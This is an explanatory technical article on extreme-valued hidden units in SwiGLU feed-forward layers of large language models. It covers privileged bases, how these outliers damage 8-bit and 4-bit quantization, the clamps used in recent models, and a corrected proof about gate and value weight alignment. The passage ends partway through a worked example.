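# Outlier channels in SwiGLU hidden layers and what they show about a privileged basis

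## What is a SwiGLU hidden unit, and what would make its axis privileged?

A large language model turns each piece of text it reads, a token, into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time. They expand the vector into a longer one, apply a nonlinear function and compress the result back to the original length. Most current open models use a type of feed-forward layer called SwiGLU. In many of these models, a few entries of the longer vector, called outlier channels, reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than nearly all the others on some tokens.

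Outliers make quantization harder. Quantization saves memory and time by storing numbers in fewer bits. A program divides a group of numbers by a common scale and rounds the results. With 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, a group whose largest value is 1,270 needs a scale of 10, so every number in the group smaller than 5 in magnitude rounds to zero. FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, uses some of its bits for an exponent, so it handles uneven sizes better. But the variant that engineers mostly use for activations has a maximum of 448, so larger values need scaling down, and the smallest values in the group then round to zero.

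Each outlier channel is one entry of the hidden vector, and so one axis of a space with thousands of axes. An extreme value could instead lie along a direction that combines many axes, which would spread it thinly over all the entries. The fact that it lies on a single axis suggests that something singles out individual hidden units. Whether this also means that each unit represents something depends on what a hidden unit is.

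### One hidden unit in numbers

Noam Shazeer, an engineer at Google, proposed the layer along with several close relatives (Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*). For a token's vector $x$ it computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{value}}\,x\big), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The three matrices are the gate projection, the value projection and the down projection. (Many papers write SiLU for Swish and "up" for the value projection.)

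A hidden unit is one coordinate of the product vector inside the large brackets. Unit $i$ corresponds to row $i$ of the gate and value projections and column $i$ of the down projection.

In a toy model whose tokens have two coordinates, a hidden unit with gate row $(1, 1)$, value row $(2, -1)$ and down column $(0.5, -1)$ receives the token $x = (3, 1)$. The gate row gives $3 + 1 = 4$, which Swish turns into 3.93, and the value row gives $6 - 1 = 5$. The unit's value is $3.93 \times 5$, or 19.6, so it adds 19.6 times its down column, $(9.8, -19.6)$, to the layer's output. If the gate row were $(-1, -1)$ instead, it would give −4, which Swish turns into −0.07. The gate would then be nearly closed, and the unit's value would be only −0.36.

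Doubling the token to $(6, 2)$, with the original gate row, raises the unit's value from 19.6 to 80, about fourfold. In an older feed-forward layer with a ReLU function and no bias terms, doubling the input at most doubles a hidden value. The difference comes from the multiplication, which is easiest to see without Swish. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) studies this simpler version, called a bilinear layer. In such a layer, the example unit computes $(x_1 + x_2)(2x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1^2 + x_1x_2 - x_2^2$, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. A unit of this kind can produce extreme values much more easily than a ReLU unit can.

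The layer's output is the sum of all down columns, each weighted by its unit's value. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this in *Prox* to decide which units a model can skip. Keeping only the 30 percent of hidden units with the largest values on each token raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by less than 3 percent in most of the models they tested. So the size of a unit's value is at least a rough guide to how much the unit contributes.

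Shazeer justified the design empirically. He cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the third matrix, and SwiGLU reached a held-out log-perplexity of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation for the result and credited "divine benevolence". Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

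### The hidden layer and the residual stream

Every layer adds its output to the token's vector and hands the sum on. This running sum is the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for Llama-style models as

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + F(\text{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $F$ is an attention or feed-forward layer and $d$ is the number of residual coordinates. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root of its mean squared entry, so that what reaches the layer always has length $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a learned factor for each coordinate. The doubled token of the toy example would therefore look the same to a real layer as the original. A real hidden unit gets a huge value only when its rows are long, or when the input points unusually far along them.

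Researchers report outliers in both the residual stream and the hidden layer, and the two are easy to confuse. In the residual stream, a *massive activation* is an extreme value in a few coordinates of a few tokens. These tokens, which Sun and colleagues call spike tokens, are usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. The stream is a running sum, so a massive activation that an early layer adds stays there until a late layer adds its opposite. A hidden value exists for only one token inside one layer. The layer multiplies the unit's down column by it, and the next layer computes a new set of hidden values. The hidden layer is also typically three or four times as wide as the residual stream.

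In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, an index can refer to one of 2,048 residual coordinates or to one of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed the model random five-token sequences and looked at the input of its second feed-forward layer. In their example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and values below 2 in size in every other coordinate, while the other four tokens had nothing unusual in coordinate 894. This input drives hidden unit 1417, whose down column then supplies most of the massive activation in the output. The numbers 894 and 1417 index different spaces. Mao and colleagues use "channel" for a residual coordinate, but other papers use it for a hidden unit, so it helps to check which vector a reported outlier is in.

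Massive activations often occur on the same tokens as attention sinks. For each token, every attention head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the ones before it. An attention sink is a token that receives much of this weight from many heads, whatever its content. Sun and colleagues observe this overlap, but find that they can suppress either the sinks or the massive activations without suppressing the other or harming the model's predictions.

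### Which axes the architecture fixes

Only some vectors in a neural network have meaningful axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a test. Suppose we apply an invertible matrix $M$ to a vector and apply $M^{-1}$ in the weights that read it. If the network still computes exactly what it did before, the vector's axes were arbitrary and its basis is non-privileged. If something in the architecture prevents this change, the basis is privileged. More broadly, a privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from arbitrary directions in the same space. This definition has caused a good deal of confusion because either the architecture or the training can make a basis privileged.

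The exchange fails for the SwiGLU hidden layer because rotating the gate and value readings does not generally rotate their product. Suppose two hidden units have gate readings after Swish of $(1, 0)$ and value readings of $(0, 1)$, so their products are $(0, 0)$. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The products are then $(-0.5, 0.5)$, but rotating the original products would leave them at $(0, 0)$. Lau and Su (2026) state in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that for most rotations $Q$, $(Qa) \odot (Qb)$ differs from $Q(a \odot b)$, and that Swish does not commute with $Q$ either.

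A different choice of gate and value weights cannot always produce the rotated hidden layer, as a two-unit example shows. Suppose the input is $x = (x_1, x_2)$, the first unit's gate and value rows both select $x_1$, and the second unit's both select $x_2$. The units' values are then $x_1\text{Swish}(x_1)$ and $x_2\text{Swish}(x_2)$. Neither is ever negative, and each is zero only when its own coordinate is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, one new coordinate is their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which is zero only at $x = (0, 0)$. Every SwiGLU unit is zero along the entire line of inputs perpendicular to its value row, so no gate row and value row can produce this coordinate.

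Some changes to the weights leave the layer's output unchanged. One can reorder the hidden units if the gate rows, value rows and down columns move together. One can also multiply a value row by any non-zero number and divide the matching down column by the same number, a symmetry that *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes out for gated layers in general. The gate row cannot be rescaled this way, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes, because Swish is not proportional to its input. For example, Swish(2) is 1.76, while twice Swish(1) is 1.46.

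Because of the value-row symmetry, the architecture fixes the axes of the hidden layer but not the scale along each axis. This matters for outliers because a hidden value can change size without changing the model's output. For example, dividing one value row by 100 and multiplying its down column by 100 turns a hidden value of 5,000 into 50 and leaves every output the same. However, weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls the row and column towards equal lengths. It shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step, much as a penalty on their squared size would. A value row of length 10 and a down column of length 0.1 have a total squared size of 100.01, whereas lengths of 1 and 1 produce the same output with a total of 2.

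Unlike the hidden units, the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes. If every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse, the numbers in the stream change but every hidden value and prediction stays the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this difference to line up separately trained networks, with rotations for the residual stream and only permutations for the feed-forward hidden units. A rotation preserves length, so it does not affect plain RMSNorm, but the learned factors apply to particular coordinates and must first be folded into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes too. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rotated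 a trained model whose normalization had neither complication and found a negligible change in its loss.

The same three researchers found outliers among residual coordinates, although this argument implies that no coordinate should stand out. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values beyond their outlier threshold. They provisionally attribute the outliers to the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately. Whatever the cause, these outliers show that training can put structure on axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary.

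### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Hidden units form a privileged basis" can therefore mean at least three things. The weakest is that *the architecture fixes a set of axes*. This can be shown with algebra alone, and the argument about the zero line already showed it for SwiGLU. It is as true of a layer with random weights as of a trained one, so it cannot explain why a few units out of thousands become outliers.

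A stronger claim is that training puts unusual structure on those axes. Testing it requires measurements and, above all, a baseline. A common measure is kurtosis, the mean fourth power of a vector's entries divided by the square of their mean square. It shows how much a few entries dominate. For example, if only one of 8,192 entries is nonzero, the kurtosis is 8,192. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah use 3 as their baseline, because the entries of a vector pointing in a random direction look like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero, which has a kurtosis of 3. Their trained residual streams had a kurtosis far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They add that a kurtosis of 3 would not prove that the axes are not privileged, since features can happen to have Gaussian values.

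That baseline does not apply to the SwiGLU hidden layer. The product of two independent Gaussian variables with mean zero has a kurtosis of 9, so a bilinear layer with independent random Gaussian weights starts near 9, and Swish raises the figure further. A random rotation would bring it back to about 3. This difference correctly indicates a privileged basis, but the multiplication can produce it without any training. Showing that training also helps privilege the basis requires comparing the trained layer with the same layer at initialization, or with another control that keeps the product and removes the training. Kurtosis also doesn't show which units are large or on which tokens. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes another measurement, which tests whether activation vectors are concentrated near the privileged axes, away from them, or neither. It needs the same kind of control.

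The strongest claim is that *each unit has a meaning of its own*, some describable property of the input that makes it respond. Neither of the other two claims implies this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues state in their toy-model paper that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with it, and they explain why features often might not. A network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction at an angle to the units' axes, which is called superposition. Many units respond to several unrelated things; a unit in an image network, for example, might respond to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

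To support the third claim, someone has to examine what makes individual units respond, preferably without knowing which answer would be welcome. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had people read the text that activated a hidden unit and look for a clear hypothesis that explained it, without knowing which type of model the unit came from. They found one for 35 percent of units in ordinary models and 60 percent in models with an activation function that favours single large entries, although the gain shrank in the largest models. A quick hypothesis is also fairly weak evidence, since it may fit the strongest responses and miss the rest. The best-supported cases come from image networks, where other researchers used seven separate lines of evidence to show that a handful of units detect curves. For an outlier channel, similar support would require a description that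 predicts when the unit becomes large and when it stays small, and an intervention on the unit that changes the model's behaviour in the way the description implies.

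## Where do the extreme hidden values occur, and how large are they?

An early systematic search for these values came from quantization research. In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) ran 512 text samples from C4, a large collection of web pages, through a range of open models and recorded the largest magnitude that entered each weight matrix. They compared four inputs in each layer: the input to attention's query, key and value matrices, the input to attention's output matrix, the input to the gate and value projections, and the input to the down projection, which is the vector of hidden units.

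The down projection's input reached extreme values in a few early and late layers of models with gated feed-forward layers, such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, but stayed modest in models with the older ungated design. Both groups had very large values in the residual stream, so those values alone can't explain the difference. The comparison used already trained models that also differ in other ways, so it shows that hidden outliers are associated with gating, but not that gating is the only cause.

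The layers with extreme hidden values match those where a massive activation starts and ends. When an early layer had extreme hidden values, the residual stream also grew sharply there and stayed large until a late layer that also had extreme hidden values.

In the affected layers, only a couple of tokens per text, such as the opening marker, a newline or an apostrophe, had extreme values. The largest value occurred at the first instance of such a token, and later copies had modest values. So a token's identity alone does not determine whether it has extreme values.

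To measure how uneven the tokens were, Yang and colleagues took the largest input value on each token and divided the highest of these by their median. They ranked all the inputs by this ratio, and then quantized only four of them at a time to 8 bits. The resulting perplexities were:

| Model | No quantization | Four highest ratios | Four middle ratios | Four lowest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
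| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.37 | 11.77 | 7.38 | 7.40 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.84 | 15.09 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.35 | 69.45 | 8.35 | 8.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 10.85 | 85.83 | 10.94 | 10.87 |

LLaMA-2-7B has 128 such inputs, so four of them account for nearly all the trouble. (Gemma uses a close relative of SwiGLU with a different gate function.)

Two repairs confirm the pattern. When Yang and colleagues quantized all of LLaMA-2-13B to 8 bits, its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 4.79 to 34.09. Keeping 6 of its 160 inputs in 16 bits reduced this to 5.24. In the other repair, they left every input quantized but put three tokens (the opening marker, "then" and a comma) in front of each text and had the model process those tokens once in 16 bits. The extreme values then fell on those three tokens, and perplexity was 6.00.

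The ratios also show roughly how large the extreme values are. In Mistral-7B, 3 of the 128 inputs had a ratio above 49, and in LLaMA-3-70B, 3 of the 320 inputs had a ratio above 78.

### What one large value costs

Suppose the largest hidden value in a layer is 1,000 and all tokens share one scale, which is called per-tensor quantization. With 8-bit integers, the step between levels is then 1,000/127, or about 7.9, so values with magnitude below about 3.9 round to zero. If most hidden values are around 1, one extreme value on a single token therefore causes nearly all the hidden values in that layer to round to zero, including those of other tokens.

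Giving each token its own scale limits the damage to the spike token. On a token whose largest value is 5, the steps are only 0.04 wide, and a value of 1 is rounded to 0.98. Yang and colleagues found that per-token scaling loses almost no accuracy at 8 bits, although it runs more slowly.

Large values do more damage at 4 bits, because the largest integer is then only 7. A token's values of 1 round to zero once its largest value exceeds 14, compared with 254 at 8 bits. Units that are only moderately larger than their neighbours, and that per-token scaling makes harmless at 8 bits, can therefore ruin a 4-bit model if they are large on many tokens.

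### Few layers, few tokens or few units

Papers often describe outliers as concentrated, which can mean that they occur in few layers, on few tokens or in few hidden units. Yang and colleagues established the first two for the models they tested. The third matters most for whether training singles out individual axes, but their method can't establish it because it keeps only the largest value on each token. A token on which one unit reaches 1,000 gets the same score as a token on which 500 units do.

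Kurtosis can be computed across tokens or across hidden units. Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, computed it across the hidden units of each token, then averaged over tokens and layers. They compared a Llama-style model of 1.5 billion parameters with a redesigned, ungated one over 100 billion tokens of training. The two had similar losses, but kurtosis in the Llama-style model's hidden layers was orders of magnitude higher.

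Gating roughly triples kurtosis even in an untrained layer, but that effect is too small to explain a gap of orders of magnitude. The comparison does not identify what else caused the gap, because the redesign also changed the normalization and the attention layers. The figures are averages over layers and tokens, so they also don't show where the dominant units are.

*Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (Liu, 2026) provides a third group of numbers, from one small model with 300 million parameters. Liu computed the kurtosis of each hidden unit across 1.5 million tokens of held-out text, then took the highest kurtosis in each layer and averaged these over the layers, which gave about 1,900. This version of kurtosis subtracts the mean and the Gaussian value of 3, but the difference hardly matters at this size. A unit that is zero on most tokens and equally large on the remaining one in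 1,900 would have about this kurtosis. The figure therefore shows that the most extreme unit of a typical layer is large only rarely, but not how that unit compares with its neighbours.

A unit's value row can be rescaled without changing the model's output. This rescaling changes the kurtosis across units, but not the unit's own kurtosis across tokens.

### Outlier units in larger recent models

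Many recent models replace the single feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller SwiGLU networks. A router sends each token to a few of these experts. Each expert has its own hidden units, so outliers can also be concentrated in a few experts.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, looked for outlier units in a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters. They ranked the hidden units by the L2 norm of each unit's values across tokens. Certain units had much larger norms than the rest, in both ordinary experts and shared experts. Shared experts process every token, so selective routing can't be the whole explanation.

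This measure directly shows how concentrated the values are in particular units, but not how they are distributed across tokens. A unit that reaches 1,000 once gets the same score as one that reaches 10 on 10,000 tokens. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the hidden values after 400 billion tokens of training, and the full range was far wider than the range of the middle 98 percent. Extreme values were therefore rare among token-unit pairs, but this alone doesn't show whether they cluster on particular tokens or in particular units.

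*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's technical report on its open-weight model with 196 billion parameters, provides the clearest evidence for a very large model. Each of the model's 42 mixture-of-experts layers has 288 ordinary experts and one shared expert. During training, the output of one or two experts in some of the deepest layers grew rapidly, while that of the typical expert in the same layer stayed stable. This happened in layer 45, the last, but not in layer 38. The training loss barely changed, so the developers could see the problem only by comparing the largest expert output in a layer with the median.

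They then examined the gate and value readings inside the affected experts. Write $a$ for the vector of gate readings after Swish and $b$ for the vector of value readings. Neither was unusually long compared with those of normal experts. But in the affected experts,

$$\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert \approx \lVert a \odot b \rVert .$$

The two sides are nearly equal only if $a$ and $b$ have almost all their length in the same very few units, and exactly equal only if they have all of it in the same single unit. Suppose an expert has 100 hidden units and every entry of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Both vectors have length 10, so the left side is 100, but the right side, the length of the product vector, is only 10. If $a$ and $b$ are instead 10 in the same unit and zero elsewhere, both sides are 100. When both vectors are spread evenly over the same $k$ units, the right side is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times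 the left.

An expert can thus produce an extreme value without unusually long gate or value readings, provided both are large in the same channel. The developers describe $a$ and $b$ as highly aligned. This alignment is between two activation vectors on particular tokens, whereas the alignment of a unit's gate row and value row is a property of its weights.

*Step 3.5 Flash* also reports large values on punctuation and special tokens, mainly in shallow layers, but these did not grow quickly and the developers did not regard them as a fault. The extreme values in the affected experts occurred on the first token of certain frequent two-token sequences, so the outliers that worried StepFun were on different tokens from many of those that Yang and colleagues found.

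### How much of the 4-bit error comes from hidden units?

Hidden outliers are the largest problem in some quantization schemes and a smaller one in others. Liu separated the sources of error in the 300-million-parameter model, quantizing weights and activations to 4 bits with a separate activation scale for each token. Liu divides the weight matrices into readers, which take the normalized residual stream as input, and generators, which take values computed inside the layer. The readers are attention's query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward layer's gate and value projections. The generators are attention's output matrix and the down projection.

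Quantizing everything raised perplexity from 23.6 to 1,727. Liu then kept some matrices and their inputs at 16 bits and quantized the rest. The same test on a second model, trained to have much smaller outliers in what the readers receive, helps separate the two sources:

| Matrices kept at 16 bits | Ordinary model | Model with reduced residual outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,727 | 119 |
| All readers | 31.3 | 31.0 |
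| Attention's output matrix | 1,623 | 123 |
| Down projection | 719 | 59.9 |
| All | 23.6 | 23.7 |

Protecting the readers removed about 94 percent of the added loss in the ordinary model, even though the hidden layer had much higher kurtosis than the residual stream. This is probably because the residual outliers occur on more tokens. With per-token scaling, a hidden unit that is large on one token in 2,000 inflates few scales, despite its very high kurtosis across tokens. A residual coordinate that is large on every token inflates all of them without having high kurtosis.

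The second model was trained with 64 of its 1,024 residual coordinates set apart and a penalty on large values in them. This lowered the kurtosis of the inputs to attention's first matrices from 35.9 to 2.85, but left that of the hidden units almost unchanged, at 1,860 instead of 1,921. Liu explains that limiting the gate and value readings separately only loosely limits their product, because both can be large on the same tokens. If both stay below 30, their product can still approach 900.

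With the readers protected, perplexity stayed near 31 in both models. Liu attributes most of the remaining error to the down projection. The table supports this indirectly, since protecting the down projection helped both models far more than protecting attention's output matrix did. But Liu did not test a model with both the readers and the down projection at 16 bits, which would have measured the down projection's share directly. The results come from one training run per model, and Liu does not claim that they apply to models with billions of parameters.

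Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a handful of inputs with extreme token ratios caused nearly all the damage. They quantized to 8 bits with one scale for all tokens, which makes rare spikes much more harmful. The results are compatible, and they show that the damage from a hidden outlier depends heavily on which other values share its scale.

### Clamps in released models

Some developers now limit hidden values during training. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss clamps the value readings and caps the gate readings before multiplying them. They describe this as a way to suppress outliers and stabilize training.

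DeepSeek credits OpenAI for the clamp in its own V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the clamp keeps value readings between −10 and 10 and gate readings at or below 10. The gate needs no lower limit because Swish never falls below about −0.28. These limits keep every hidden value between −100 and 100.

DeepSeek's developers introduced the clamp because of sudden jumps in the training loss. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. They found that the jumps consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing seemed to make these outliers worse. They write that the clamp eliminated the outliers and helped stabilize training without hurting performance, but that they don't fully understand why. They also changed how the router works, so the final training runs do not isolate the effect of the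 clamp.

StepFun, which cites gpt-oss as a precedent, compared two remedies. Shrinking an expert's weight matrix whenever its output on some token became too long only delayed the growth. Clipping the hidden values just before the down projection kept the growth under control. This result is unsurprising given the finding that $a$ and $b$ had normal lengths and only their product was extreme. The developers expected clipping to do little harm because normal hidden values rarely reach the threshold.

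A smoother version replaces a reading $z$ with $b \tanh(z/b)$, which barely changes small readings and levels off at $b$ for large ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a layer, based on the one in Kimi K3, another recent model. The layer limits the gate to 4 and the value reading to 25, so the largest possible hidden value is again 100.

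A value of 100 is well below FP8's maximum of 448. With 8-bit integers and one scale for all tokens, a maximum of 100 would give a step of 0.79, so a value of 1 would round to 0.79. With 4-bit integers the step would be 14.3, and a value of 1 would round to 0. Clamps at these limits can therefore remove the most extreme values and still leave outliers large enough to make small values round to 0 at 4 bits.

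The effect of limiting gate values also seems to depend on whether the model was trained with the limit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a gate whose output falls again once its input passes a certain point. Models trained with this gate from the start performed about as well as SwiGLU models. But trained SwiGLU models were sensitive to having their large gate values removed or capped. The proposed explanation is that a model adapts to whatever range its gate allows during training.

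*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that directly clipping outliers hurts both stability and performance. The outliers in its experiments include massive activations in the residual stream, so this result does not contradict DeepSeek's experience with hidden values. It does suggest that a clamp's effect depends on which vector it limits.

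## Why do the gate and value weights of an outlier channel align?

A hidden unit reaches an extreme value when its gate and value readings are both large on the same token. This happens easily if the unit's gate row and value row point in nearly the same direction, because an input that lies along one then also lies along the other. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, tracked this alignment as it developed in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and gave a proof that weight decay causes it. The observation is convincing, although it covers very few channels. The proof contains an error, and the corrected version explains the alignment only in units that respond strongly to one kind of input.

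### A training run that fails after 200 billion tokens

Earlier FP8 training runs had used at most about 100 billion tokens. Fishman and colleagues planned for 2 trillion and otherwise kept Llama 2's training settings. The loss of their FP8 run matched that of a 16-bit run until about 200 billion tokens, then diverged.

They used delayed scaling, in which the program chooses the scale for a group of numbers from the largest values in recent training steps. This fails when a value suddenly far exceeds the recent ones. If the recent maximum is 40, the program multiplies by 11.2 to fill FP8's range up to 448. A value of 400 then becomes 4,480, ten times the limit. Early in training, the largest activation in each layer stayed stable over 50 steps, but after 200 billion tokens, much larger values appeared sporadically.

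To locate the problem, Fishman and colleagues kept the hidden values, which are the input to the down projection, in 16 bits and left the rest of the FP8 setup unchanged. This run converged, and the model scored about as well on language benchmarks as the 16-bit one. Storing the hidden values in FP8 was therefore necessary for the divergence. Training also converged with Smooth-SwiGLU, a version of the layer that rescales the hidden units.

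They conclude that normalization and attention did not cause the instability. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because 16-bit storage protects large hidden values wherever they come from, so other layers could still have helped produce them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite earlier work that found outlier amplification in gated layers in general and in normalization before each layer, with poor signal propagation as the suspected root cause.

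Fishman and colleagues also trained a GPT-3-style model with 125 million parameters in FP8 and saw no instability. It used GELU, an ungated activation function, but it was also 56 times smaller than the Llama model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SwiGLU. FP8 training can evidently fail without SwiGLU too. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, another GELU model of about the same size, in a harsher FP8 setup that included the normalization layers. Its perplexity was 169.81, compared with 20.04 in 16 bits.

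The evidence for alignment comes from the weights themselves. In one outlier channel of the Llama model, the entries of the gate row and the value row had almost no correlation after 8 billion tokens. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens the correlation rose steeply, and the rows grew longer at the same time. The FP8 loss began to deteriorate around the same point. (The correlation of two rows equals their cosine if the entries of each row average zero.)

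Another outlier channel developed a strong negative correlation. Because of the value-row symmetry, this is the same phenomenon with a different sign convention.

### How alignment and length affect a hidden value

If a unit's gate and value rows are identical, their dot products with the input equal the same number $p$, and the unit's activation is $p\,\text{Swish}(p)$. For large positive $p$ this is nearly $p^2$, which Jiang and colleagues identify as a source of outliers in pretraining. The activation is about 100 when $p = 10$ and about 400 when $p = 20$, but only about 0.005 when $p = -10$, because the gate is nearly closed.

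This quadratic growth doesn't require a unit's rows to be aligned, although Fishman and colleagues link the two. The toy unit with gate row $(1, 1)$ and value row $(2, -1)$ had a cosine of only 0.32, and doubling its input still roughly quadrupled its value. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that if one input coordinate grows to a large value $t$ while the others stay fixed, the layer's output grows in proportion to $t^2$. Each unit whose gate opens contributes according to the product of its gate and value weights on that coordinate, whatever the other weights in the two rows are.

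Alignment does affect how large the value can get. Suppose the gate row $g$ and the value row $v$ form an angle $\varphi$. With the gate open, the largest positive value that an input of length $r$ can produce is

$$\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\, r^2\;\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}.$$

The fraction is 1/2 for perpendicular rows and 1 for aligned rows, so aligning perpendicular rows doubles the maximum, while doubling the length of both rows quadruples it. Alignment can have a greater effect on a particular token, because a perpendicular value row gives a value of zero for an input that lies exactly along the gate row.

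In the channel that Fishman and colleagues followed, length and alignment increased together, so the measurements do not show how much each contributed to the extreme values. Judging by the formula, length could account for a large part of their size.

### The theorem, line by line

Fishman and colleagues write $w_1$ for the value row and $w_2$ for the gate row. For a token with input $x_n$, let $z_n = w_2^\top x_n$ be the gate reading before Swish, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. The unit's value is then

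$$u_n = (w_1^\top x_n)\; z_n\, \sigma(z_n).$$

Training minimizes the loss $\ell_n$ summed over tokens, plus an L2 penalty of strength $\mu$ on all the weights. The part that involves this unit is

$$\sum_n \ell_n(u_n) + \frac{\mu}{2}\left(\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2\right).$$

The theorem concerns a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so the weights no longer change. It assumes that $\sigma'(z_n)$, the slope of $\sigma$, is negligible on every token, which is true when every gate is either wide open or firmly closed. The claimed conclusion is that $w_1 = w_2$ or $w_1 = -w_2$.

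Let $\delta_n$ be the rate at which the loss on token $n$ changes with the unit's value. Setting the gradients for the two rows to zero gives

$$0 = \sum_n \delta_n\, \sigma(z_n)\, x_n x_n^\top w_2 + \mu w_1,$$

$$0 = \sum_n \delta_n \big(\sigma(z_n) + z_n \sigma'(z_n)\big)\, x_n x_n^\top w_1 + \mu w_2.$$

These equations describe a balance. The penalty pulls each row towards zero, and the loss pulls it back with equal force.

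The only structural difference between the two equations is the term $z_n\sigma'(z_n)$, which appears because the gate row also controls how far the gate opens. The assumption removes it. Both sums then contain the same matrix, and dividing by $-\mu$ gives

$$w_1 = A w_2, \qquad w_2 = A w_1, \qquad A = -\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_n \delta_n\, \sigma(z_n)\, x_n x_n^\top .$$

$A$ is symmetric because each $x_n x_n^\top$ is. Substituting one equation into the other gives $w_1 = A^2 w_1$ and $w_2 = A^2 w_2$. Fishman and colleagues conclude from this that both rows are eigenvectors of $A$ with the same eigenvalue, either 1 or −1. If the eigenvalue is 1, then $w_1 = w_2$, and if it is −1, then $w_1 = -w_2$.

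### Perpendicular rows can satisfy the same equations

This last step is wrong. If $A$ has both 1 and −1 among its eigenvalues, a vector can satisfy $A^2 w = w$ without being an eigenvector of $A$. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $A$ flips the sign of the lower entry, so $A w_2 = w_1$ and $A w_1 = w_2$, even though the two rows are perpendicular.

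The equations imply that the two rows have equal length but don't determine the angle between them. The lengths are equal because $A$ is symmetric, so $w_1^\top w_1 = w_1^\top A w_2 = w_2^\top A w_1 = w_2^\top w_2$.

The theorem holds under the extra condition that 1 and −1 are not both eigenvalues of $A$. Adding the two equations gives $A(w_1 + w_2) = w_1 + w_2$, and subtracting them gives $A(w_1 - w_2) = -(w_1 - w_2)$. If −1 is not an eigenvalue, the difference must be zero and the rows are equal. If 1 is not an eigenvalue, the sum must be zero and the rows are opposite. The condition holds, for example, when $\delta_n$ has the same sign on every token, so that changing the value in one direction would reduce the loss on all of them. The theorem can fail when a larger value would reduce the loss on some tokens and a smaller one would reduce it on others.

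The exception can arise in a simple learning task. Suppose a unit has to compute the product $x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ is always large and positive and $x_1$ is positive or negative equally often. The obvious solution uses $x_2$ for the gate and $x_1$ for the value, so the gate row is $(0, 1)$ and the value row is $(1, 0)$. The gate is then always open, and Swish barely changes $x_2$, so the unit's output is almost exactly $x_1 x_2$.

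With a squared-error loss this can be worked out for two tokens, $(1, 10)$ with target 10 and $(-1, 10)$ with target −10. Let the loss be half the squared error, fix the down weight at 1 and set $\mu = 0.2$. The penalty then shortens both rows slightly, to 0.9995, and the unit outputs 9.99 and −9.99. The errors have opposite signs on the two tokens, and the matrix comes out as

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

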